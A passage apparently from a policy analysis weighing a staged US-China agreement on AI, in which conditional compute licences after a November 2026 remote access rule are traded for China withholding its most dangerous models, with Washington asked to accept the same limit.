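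Staging therefore deals well with the risk of a breach, but it does not create a reward that China wants and Congress will allow. The first stage comes closest to being feasible. The remote access rule of November 2026 angered Beijing, but it also allowed Washington to offer conditional licences for computing power that Chinese companies were already renting. China could stop publishing its most dangerous models without admitting inspectors. Washington would have to accept the same limit on American models, and the Trump administration has so far shown no sign that it would.
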